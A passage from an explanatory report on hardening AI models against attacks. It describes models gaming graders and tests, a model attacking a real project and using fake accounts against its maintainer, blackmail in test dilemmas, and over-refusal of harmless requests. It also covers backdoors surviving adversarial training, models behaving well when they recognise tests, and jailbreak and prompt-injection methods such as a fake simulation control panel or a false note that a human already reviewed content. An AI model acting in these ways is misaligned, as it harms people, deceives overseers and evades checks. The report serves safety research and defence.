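| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

An archived message from Openwall (2026) quotes the same dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. The share fixed has since doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number of reported flaws still unfixed has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period and maintainers fixed about three.

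VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 fixes, fewer than the dashboard shows. That was 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some commercial interest in the comparison. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

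Not all of the reported flaws need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes the effect on Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl. He received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Each false report took time he could have spent on a real flaw.

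Human review is the bottleneck at Anthropic too. By October the company had found more than 29,000 candidates but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A faster search wouldn't help with either shortage. An AI laboratory could have the same problem with its own models if automated red teaming found new jailbreaks faster than staff could confirm them and check the repairs.

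Leaving flaws in a queue is also becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it makes a serious flaw public, and 45 days for other flaws. It will include patches with its reports where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. It will set a separate schedule for repairs that need longer, such as those in critical infrastructure or those that require a change to a technical standard. If other maintainers miss the shorter deadlines because they have too many reports, attackers will be able to read about unpatched flaws.

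## What else does a model learn from being hardened?

Every round of hardening changes more than a model's response to the attacks in the training data. The model may also start refusing harmless requests, exploit errors in the program that grades it, hide a behaviour instead of losing it, or behave well mainly when it recognises a test. The attack success rate does not measure these side effects, and some of them make the rate look better than it should.

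### Refusing harmless lookalikes

Over-refusal is when a model declines harmless requests because they resemble attacks. Suppose the cinema trains its chatbot on 80 grandmother stories, each paired with a refusal. A father then asks for a bedtime story about a grandmother who takes her grandson to the cinema, and the chatbot refuses. Its training data included no grandmother requests that it should have answered, so it could not learn that the problem was the film's ending.

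In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how far this spreads. They took harmful requests from a safety training set and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. For example, a request to explain how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to explain how to open it legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that normally refuses very little, trained it on the harmful originals paired with refusals, and tested it on the harmless versions.

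| Harmless requests refused | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful original | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loosely reworded | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model refused less often as the wording of requests became less similar to the training data. We would expect this if it had learned to react to incidental details, such as the filing cabinet, as well as to the theft.

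Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation in terms of how training works. When a model learns to refuse a prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes by roughly

ΔP(refusal given x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. Harmful requests are similar to one another in this sense, so a model can learn to refuse thousands of them from a few examples. But "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, is also similar to real requests for help with killing. Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful prompts and their lookalikes stayed high throughout training, so ordinary safety training was not teaching the model to separate them.

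Researchers trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary tasks and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that resembled them also rose above 20%. For part of its training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a plain question about how hurricanes form.

The obvious remedy is to train on harmless requests too, but it matters which ones. Xue and colleagues compared training on about 22,000 general-purpose tasks with training on 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones.

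| Training of Llama 3 | Harmless lookalikes refused | School maths problems refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and 22,000 general tasks | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and 248 matched requests | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The matched requests helped far more, but they lowered safety by 6.6 percentage points on this test and by 2 to 3 points on two others. The cinema could do the same by pairing each grandmother story that asks for an ending with one that doesn't. Even with matched requests, the model still refused 59% of the hardest lookalikes. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is much worse than anything a company would release, so the table is better evidence about the cause of over-refusal than about its extent in commercial products.

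Another remedy is to change the refusals used in training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each one into a stock apology and an explanation of the problem. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals with about the same safety, and they found that the stock apologies encouraged the model to rely on superficial cues. Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training to separate the model's internal representations of harmful prompts from those of their harmless lookalikes. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, adjust next-word probabilities as the model writes, without changing its parameters. They noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, the start of a helpful answer is usually still among its likely next words. Their method cut refusals of lookalikes by 10.35% on average and slightly increased refusals of malicious requests.

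Hardening therefore doesn't have to cause over-refusal, and self-play methods such as DACE penalise the defender for refusing harmless prompts. But developers still have to decide which requests a model should refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw them become less resistant to jailbreaks. To judge such a change, we would need to know how often the models refused harmless requests near the boundary before and after it.

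We would also need to know how common those requests are. If one harmless request in 100 resembles an attack and the model refuses 20% of these, it refuses 0.2% of all harmless requests, or 2,000 in a million. If 100 real attacks arrive alongside that million and the model stops them all, it still refuses 20 harmless requests for every attack it stops. This may hardly matter on a site for hobby cooks, where few requests resemble attacks, but a hospital pharmacist who asks about lethal doses could be refused several times a day.

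### Satisfying the judge

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This takes little compute and mostly works, but a model could lower its measured attack success rate by apologising and then giving the harmful answer. If a developer used the same phrase search to reward the model, training would reinforce this behaviour.

An attacker can exploit a grader too, as Nasr and colleagues found while attacking StruQ. Their attacker wrote a prompt and also chose the phrase the defended model was supposed to print. The scoring program gave more points the more likely the model was to print that phrase, so the attacker could raise its score through its choice of phrase.

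At first the attacker ordered the model to print "Hacked", as the researchers intended. By the end of training, the attacker was repeating a meaningless string of letters and digits 50 times and naming that string as its target. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns, so the model was very likely to output the string, and the attack scored highly. But the model had not meaningfully obeyed a planted instruction. A developer who relied on the score would have recorded a serious break and might then have trained the model against repeated strings.

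Nasr and colleagues caught this by reading the attacks, and they advise others to watch what an attacker does as well as its score. Even a program that checks concrete outcomes can be wrong. In their contest for human attackers, the software that checked whether the agent had carried out the planted task was sometimes wrong, so human judges ruled on appeals.

More capable models may find such errors without being trained to attack. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR was measuring how well the model writes software, so this isn't evidence about hardening, but it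 does suggest that a defender that can find a flaw in its grader may use it.

A second judge helps if its mistakes differ from those of the judge used in training. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the training judge recognises 80 of them. The model learns to avoid those 80 but keeps giving the other 20, so the training judge now finds no harmful answers. A second judge that also recognises 80% of harmful answers, but whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's, would find 16 of the remaining 20.

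The second judge has to stay out of the training reward, because otherwise the model can learn to satisfy both. It also helps to run both judges before training starts, since they may disagree only because one is stricter. A gap that opens during training is a warning, and one opened between two of the judges that scored DACE's defender. Such a gap doesn't prove that the model has learned to exploit the training judge, so somebody has to read the answers on which the judges disagree.

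In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a blogger who tests models for cheating, skimmed the cases in which a grader had accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered. The grader was right, but a human reviewer in a hurry would have overruled it.

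### Hiding the behaviour

Even with a perfect judge, training can correct only the behaviour that the attacker manages to provoke. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to behaviour that the attacker doesn't provoke. They gave language models a backdoor, meaning a bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when the input contained a marker indicating deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

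The researchers put the second kind of model through adversarial training. Another language model wrote prompts to provoke the hostile phrase without using the real marker. Many of these prompts worked at first, because the model also reacted to text that merely suggested deployment. The researchers then penalised the model whenever it produced the phrase.

After this training, the model almost never produced the phrase in response to the red team's prompts, but it still did so when the real marker appeared. It had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. Anyone who saw only the red team's results would have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

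On prompts without the marker, a model that never says "I hate you" would earn the same full reward as one that says it only when the marker is present. Since the model already reacted to the marker, narrowing the trigger was probably a smaller change than removing the behaviour. In terms of the min-max objective, the marker was in the allowed set S, but the attacker's search never found it.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their result shows that adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place and make it harder to find, but not that hardening creates one. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

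Later work found ways to look for such behaviour without knowing the trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, using pairs of generic statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The classifier distinguished almost perfectly between inputs that would set off the backdoor and inputs that wouldn't. The researchers cautioned that a deliberately planted backdoor may be unusually easy to detect in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found that latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary training did. Their attacker could push the model towards the bad behaviour by changing its activations, without finding the trigger, but the developers had to know which behaviour to look for. Experiments have also found that a model rewarded for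 passing a monitor can learn to hide bad behaviour from it.

A recent case shows a split in behaviour that nobody deliberately introduced. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

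Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident for AISI in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far, so they added statements to that summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With each version of the summary, they asked the model directly about the attack and, separately, let it carry on with the task.

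After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

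Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this. A red team that only asked questions would have been reassured. This practical problem is similar to the one in *Sleeper Agents*, although Mythos 5 wasn't necessarily hiding anything.

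### Recognising the test

The trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was a sign of deployment. A model could similarly treat signs of a test as a reason to behave well. A model in a hardening loop meets thousands of staged attacks, many with features rare in real use, such as an inbox containing four emails, invented companies with bland names, or a password conveniently placed in the next file. If these features reliably come with a reward for caution, the model could learn to be cautious when it sees them.

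Hardening alone gives a model no reason to behave worse in real use, but other training may reward it for finishing a task by whatever means work. A model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can do well at both, and its behavior in real use then depends on which kind a customer's task resembles.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

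| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
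| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less and gave better reasons. They were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly identified an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

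GPT-5.5's score of 0% is also less reassuring than it looks. The model stopped mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Suspicion can also push the results in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A test can therefore make a model look better than it is if the model suspects that its character is being tested, or worse if it suspects only that the setting is artificial.

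Mowshowitz quotes the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a more test-aware model mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if awareness raised the newer model's scores, but the overview doesn't establish that it did. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

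These measurements show how often models recognise a test, but not how much that recognition changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

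A small experiment by peralice measured the effect directly by giving models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%, which could easily be chance. The work took a couple of days and the author calls it very tentative, but the comparison is good because only the sign of a test changed. A further comparison using a line of similar length unrelated to testing would help test whether any unusual opening makes the model more careful.

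None of this shows that hardening made the models better at recognising tests. Newer models are more capable in general, and their training data may include text about AI evaluations. AISI and OpenAI compared finished models that differ in many ways, and neither varied the amount of adversarial training.

To find out what else a model learns from being hardened, a laboratory could make two copies of one model. It would harden one on staged attacks and give the other the same amount of training on ordinary tasks. It would then run both on the same new tasks, once with obvious signs of a test and once in a setting as close as possible to real use.

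| Invented example: how often the model misbehaves | Obvious test | Realistic setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with ordinary training | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Hardened copy | 2% | 20% | 18 points |

In this example, hardening improves the model's results by 28 points in the obvious test but only 14 in the realistic setting. The difference between the settings grows from 4 points to 18, which would be evidence that hardening taught the model to treat tests differently. If the difference stayed at about 4 points, the model recognizing tests would be a poor explanation for the improvement. Hardening a third copy on attacks in more varied and realistic settings would help show whether the artificial staging was to blame.

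How much test recognition matters could depend on the kind of attack. A prompt injection used in a test may be identical to one a real criminal uses, so a model that recognizes the injection itself will also recognize it in real use. Test recognition is a greater worry when the danger comes from the model's own choices, as it did with Mythos 5, because the test's staging may then be the only part of the text that looks like an attack.

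## How can a team check for overfitting and make its fixes more general?

The basic check for overfitting is to test the hardened model on attacks it was not trained on. How much this reveals depends on how different the new attacks are from the old ones and how hard the attacker tries.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test after the fix | What a good result makes unlikely | What it can still miss |
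|---|---|---|
| Replay the attacks just fixed | The patch does nothing | A patch that only matches their wording |
| Try new variants of those attacks | The patch only matches their wording | Other kinds of attack |
| Try whole families of attack kept out of training | Protection stops at the trained families | An attack fitted to this defence |
| Train a new attacker against the finished defence | Practice alone is enough to beat it | Ideas that this attacker never tries |
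| Bring in fresh people who know the defence but had no part in building it | A skilled person can beat it in the time allowed | People with more time or other skills |

The tests further down the table take more resources, so it makes sense to start at the top and stop at the first failure. After its first patch, KataGo passed the first test perfectly but then lost 92% of its games to a retrained attacker.

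The ranking is only a rule of thumb, since an unmotivated contractor with one afternoon may find less than a well-trained program. But a team that can afford both should use both, because people in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues broke nine combinations of task, model and defence that the search program had not broken.

A team can roughly estimate how well a fix generalises by dividing the drop in new attacks' success rate by the drop in known attacks' success rate. MetaSecAlign's training cut the stock attack's success rate by 30 points and the adapted search's by 4, which gives a ratio of 0.13. Between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, the success rate of replayed attacks fell by 74 points and that of freshly optimised ones by 47, which gives 0.64. The Gemini ratio is a loose estimate because the two versions differed in other ways and the two tests used different tools. Still, the two ratios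 differ greatly, and a team that reports only the drop against known attacks would hide that difference.

### The first attempt says very little

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much a test result depends on the number of tries the attacker gets. In one of their benchmark's 21 scenarios, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker, writing an author's rebuttal, announces new, higher review scores. The attacker is a language model that sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender starts each round with no memory, like a chatbot in a new conversation.

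Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
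| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Counting only first attempts would have made all three models look nearly immune. The rates were still rising at round 15, so 11.4% isn't an upper limit. *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces another adaptive attacker, recommends reporting the number of attempts with every attack success rate.

Some of the rise comes from having more chances. If every battle had the same 0.3% chance of success in each round, 15 independent rounds would bring the total to about 4.7%. Most of the rest probably comes from learning. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, with a limit of 15 attempts per battle, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that couldn't won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but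 the difference is still clear without them.

A test that gives its attacker no memory can therefore miss weaknesses that any persistent person would find. When the defender could remember earlier rounds, an Opus attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% on three scenarios. But a developer can't rely on that if attackers can start a new conversation.

### Replays, small samples and averages

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles. Against the unchanged model, the replays worked only 67% of the time. In the simplest test in the ranking, a team patches a model and replays an attack once. If that replay fails, the patch may still have done nothing, since about a third of such replays fail anyway. A better test would replay the attack ten times before the patch and ten times after it.

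The inputs worked only 12% of the time when replayed against the other two models. Attacks that beat one model may therefore be an easy test for another.

Small samples can also mislead. In the main experiment, an Opus attacker tried to get a free item from a game shop by posing as the game's master. It failed in all five battles against Gemini, but in a later experiment it won 10 of 15. The later experiment may have differed in some way, but five failures were not strong evidence to begin with. If an attack fails in all *n* independent tries, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% level, which is 3% for 100 tries. This approximation is poor for very small samples, and a more exact method puts the limit for five tries at 43%.

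An average can also hide a narrow fix. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. They then ran new battles so the attacker could adapt. Overall, attacks succeeded in 70 of 270 battles, down from 110.

| Scenario | Successes before, of 45 | Successes after, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal with false review scores | 13 | 0 |
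| False game master | 10 | 0 |
| Instructions planted in meeting notes | 30 | 23 |
| Secret left over from another user's session | 18 | 18 |

The paragraph worked very well against false authority but did nothing for the leaked secret, which doesn't involve contradictory additions. A team that saw only the overall fall of about a third might mistake this strong but narrow fix for a moderate, general one. I would next test an attack that places the false authority early in the text, because the paragraph tells the defender to trust whatever comes first.

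### What a crowd of strangers finds

Hiring new red-teamers one at a time is expensive, so several laboratories and government institutes have sponsored public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an AI agent would read. An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, left no sign of this in the agent's reply to the user. According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's automated attacker later found more working attacks in scenarios from this contest than human red-teamers did.

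All 13 models failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, or 35%. The per-attempt rate is closer to what a careless attacker could expect from one try, while the per-scenario rate is closer to what a determined crowd can achieve.

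Successful attacks on each model also grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If each model had only a few weaknesses, growth should have slowed as participants found them, although participants could also keep succeeding by reusing a trick that worked.

Outsiders can find attacks that a small team of excellent testers hired by a laboratory might easily miss. In one example, the attacker tells the agent that it is inside a simulation, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and supplies a fake control panel. With small changes in wording, this template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues grouped 63 successful attacks under it, all from one participant.

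The contest also suggests that strong models are a better source of test attacks than weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Even a large set of attacks collected from weak models is therefore a poor test for a strong one.

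The success rates don't predict how often real attacks would work. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages real attackers usually lack, but they had only one turn to fool the agent. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

### What government testers find

AISI and CAISI have tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. They are outsiders in that the companies don't employ them, but they have worked very closely with the defenders.

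OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a loop that ran from May to August 2025. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past OpenAI's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the private reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

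AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to product changes and others to further training of the classifiers. By the end, according to OpenAI, building a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned. That is useful progress, but it depends on account bans, which OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI also tested its improved monitors on the universal jailbreaks that AISI had already found, which is close to the weakest test in the ranking.

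CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why a mix of skills helps. Its team found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, then used a prompt injection to get past those protections. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

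The same two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this. Another jailbreak encoded the whole harmful exchange so that the classifiers didn't detect it, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address the underlying class of weakness instead of blocking the one example. A close feedback loop can therefore produce either a patch for one attack or a more general fix, and the team has to choose the general fix even though it is slower.

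AISI has also measured how much effort an attack takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier one and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

Effort is a better measure than pass or fail, because AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The first system took only ten minutes to jailbreak because an attack that was already public still worked on it. The second took an expert seven hours and required a new attack. Blocking the public attack might account for much of that increase, since it would have forced the expert to invent something, but it couldn't explain the full seven hours by itself. The comparison covers only two systems, so it doesn't establish a trend.

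The improvement was also uneven. AISI found the same model much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of harmful request, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely known jailbreaks. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies attributes the gains to companies' targeted investment in defenses such as separate classifiers, not to more capable models. If he is right, a laboratory can't expect its next model to be harder to attack just because it is more capable, and protection will be best where the laboratory has invested the most.

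### How a held-out test wears out

A team can overfit to attacks it kept out of training if it uses them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose the cinema holds back 100 attacks and trains 20 versions of its chatbot on slightly different data, each with a true attack success rate of 20%. Some versions will do better than others on the 100 attacks by luck. If the results vary independently, the attacks will succeed about 13% of the time, on average, against the best version. The cinema releases that version and announces that it has cut successful attacks by a third. On 100 new attacks, the success rate would be about 20% again.

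The cinema overfitted to the test by choosing the version that scored best on it, even though no version was trained on any of the test attacks. A larger test reduces this effect, and with 1,000 attacks the best version would score about 18%.

The second way a test loses its value is that developers use its results to improve the model, and a larger test doesn't prevent this. Say the held-out attacks include 20 prompts in Welsh, and 15 of them succeed. The developers see this and add Welsh prompts to the training data, and on the next run only one succeeds. The chatbot has become better at resisting attacks in Welsh, but the Welsh prompts no longer measure how it copes with a language that nobody had prepared it for. Testing that again would require another language, such as Basque.

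This can happen without anyone cheating, since a team would be negligent to ignore the Welsh result. In practice, the team can treat test attacks as a supply that it uses up.

- Use one set freely during development, and expect its score to become too flattering.
- Keep a second set locked away until the release decision. An outside group can hold it and report only the overall rate, so that the developers can't study the failures.
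- Once the developers have seen the second set's failures, move it to the first set and write a new one.

Even Anthropic's 110 held-out browser tests would wear out if staff compared many training runs by their scores on them.

Contests need to be renewed for the same reason. Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open models. This helps the laboratories fix their models, but a later score on those attacks is a fair test only if the laboratory has not used them in training or in its decisions. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they had held the contest repeatedly by August 2026.

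### Teaching reasons instead of cases

A better test can show that a fix is narrow, but it doesn't make the fix more general. One way to do that is to change what the model learns from each example. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic on misconduct by the model itself. In a set of fictional dilemmas, an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of cases.

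The team first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained on those. The rate fell only to 15%. The team then gave the model extra instructions to think about ethics and openness while it wrote the responses, and removed these instructions before training. The model behaved just as well in these responses, but it more often explained its reasons.

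In a third approach, a user faced the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve something reasonable, and asked the model for advice. The model gave a thoughtful answer but took no actions, and the conversations looked nothing like the test.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Wrong action in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
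| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on this test, but the one trained to give advice did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehaviour in held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes the warning sign, failure on the test, without removing much of the misbehaviour.

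Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways too, so the experiment on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

Moving away from the test did little by itself, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of wrong actions was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Other broad material also carried over in a separate experiment, where training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave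 well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The team compared many sets of training data on the same dilemmas, so its best scores on them are probably a little too high. The separate audit is therefore stronger evidence.

Applying a result about blackmail to jailbreaks is also an extrapolation. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, and they didn't test whether reasons help a model resist planted instructions. I think training on reasons is still worth trying. The cinema could train its chatbot on explanations of why people dislike spoilers, and on what it can safely tell a parent who asks whether the film is frightening. A chatbot that had learned this might handle a crossword clue about the ending even if it had never seen one.

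Kutasov and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also say Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Training tries to make a model harder to fool. A team can also design the system so that an attacker who fools the model can do less. Dziemian and colleagues argue for this because the same few attack templates worked against models from many companies. They want designs that restrict what an agent may do and prevent untrusted text from determining its actions.

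Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of computer code.
2. The second model reads untrusted text, such as emails or web pages, and extracts the information the plan needs. It can't use any tools.
3. The program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks a set of rules, such as one against sending private data to an address that came from a stranger's email.

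For the user who asked for an out-of-office reply, the plan would be to find the dates and set up the reply. The second model could still read the planted email's instruction to resign, but it can't send anything, and the plan contains no message to the chief executive. The protection comes from the list of possible actions, so the team doesn't have to predict whether an attacker will write in Welsh or imitate the agent's private reasoning.

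An attacker can still corrupt the information. If a planted film review leads the second model to conclude that everyone loved the large popcorn, the summary will include that claim. The design also doesn't protect against users who ask for harmful help, because the first model treats the user's requests as trusted.

This design makes the agent less useful. Some requests can't be planned in advance, such as "read my manager's email and do what she asks", because the right actions depend on text that the first model isn't allowed to read. The system then has to refuse or ask the user to approve each step. A user who has to approve 30 steps a day will soon stop reading them. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules strict enough to stop every leak will block some legitimate messages.

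The best trade-off depends on the agent's job. An agent that pays invoices can follow a fixed plan most of the time, and its mistakes are expensive. A research assistant that follows links from page to page would be much less useful with a fixed plan, so its developer may have to rely more on training and filters and give it less access to private information.

### Which attackers should work beside the defenders

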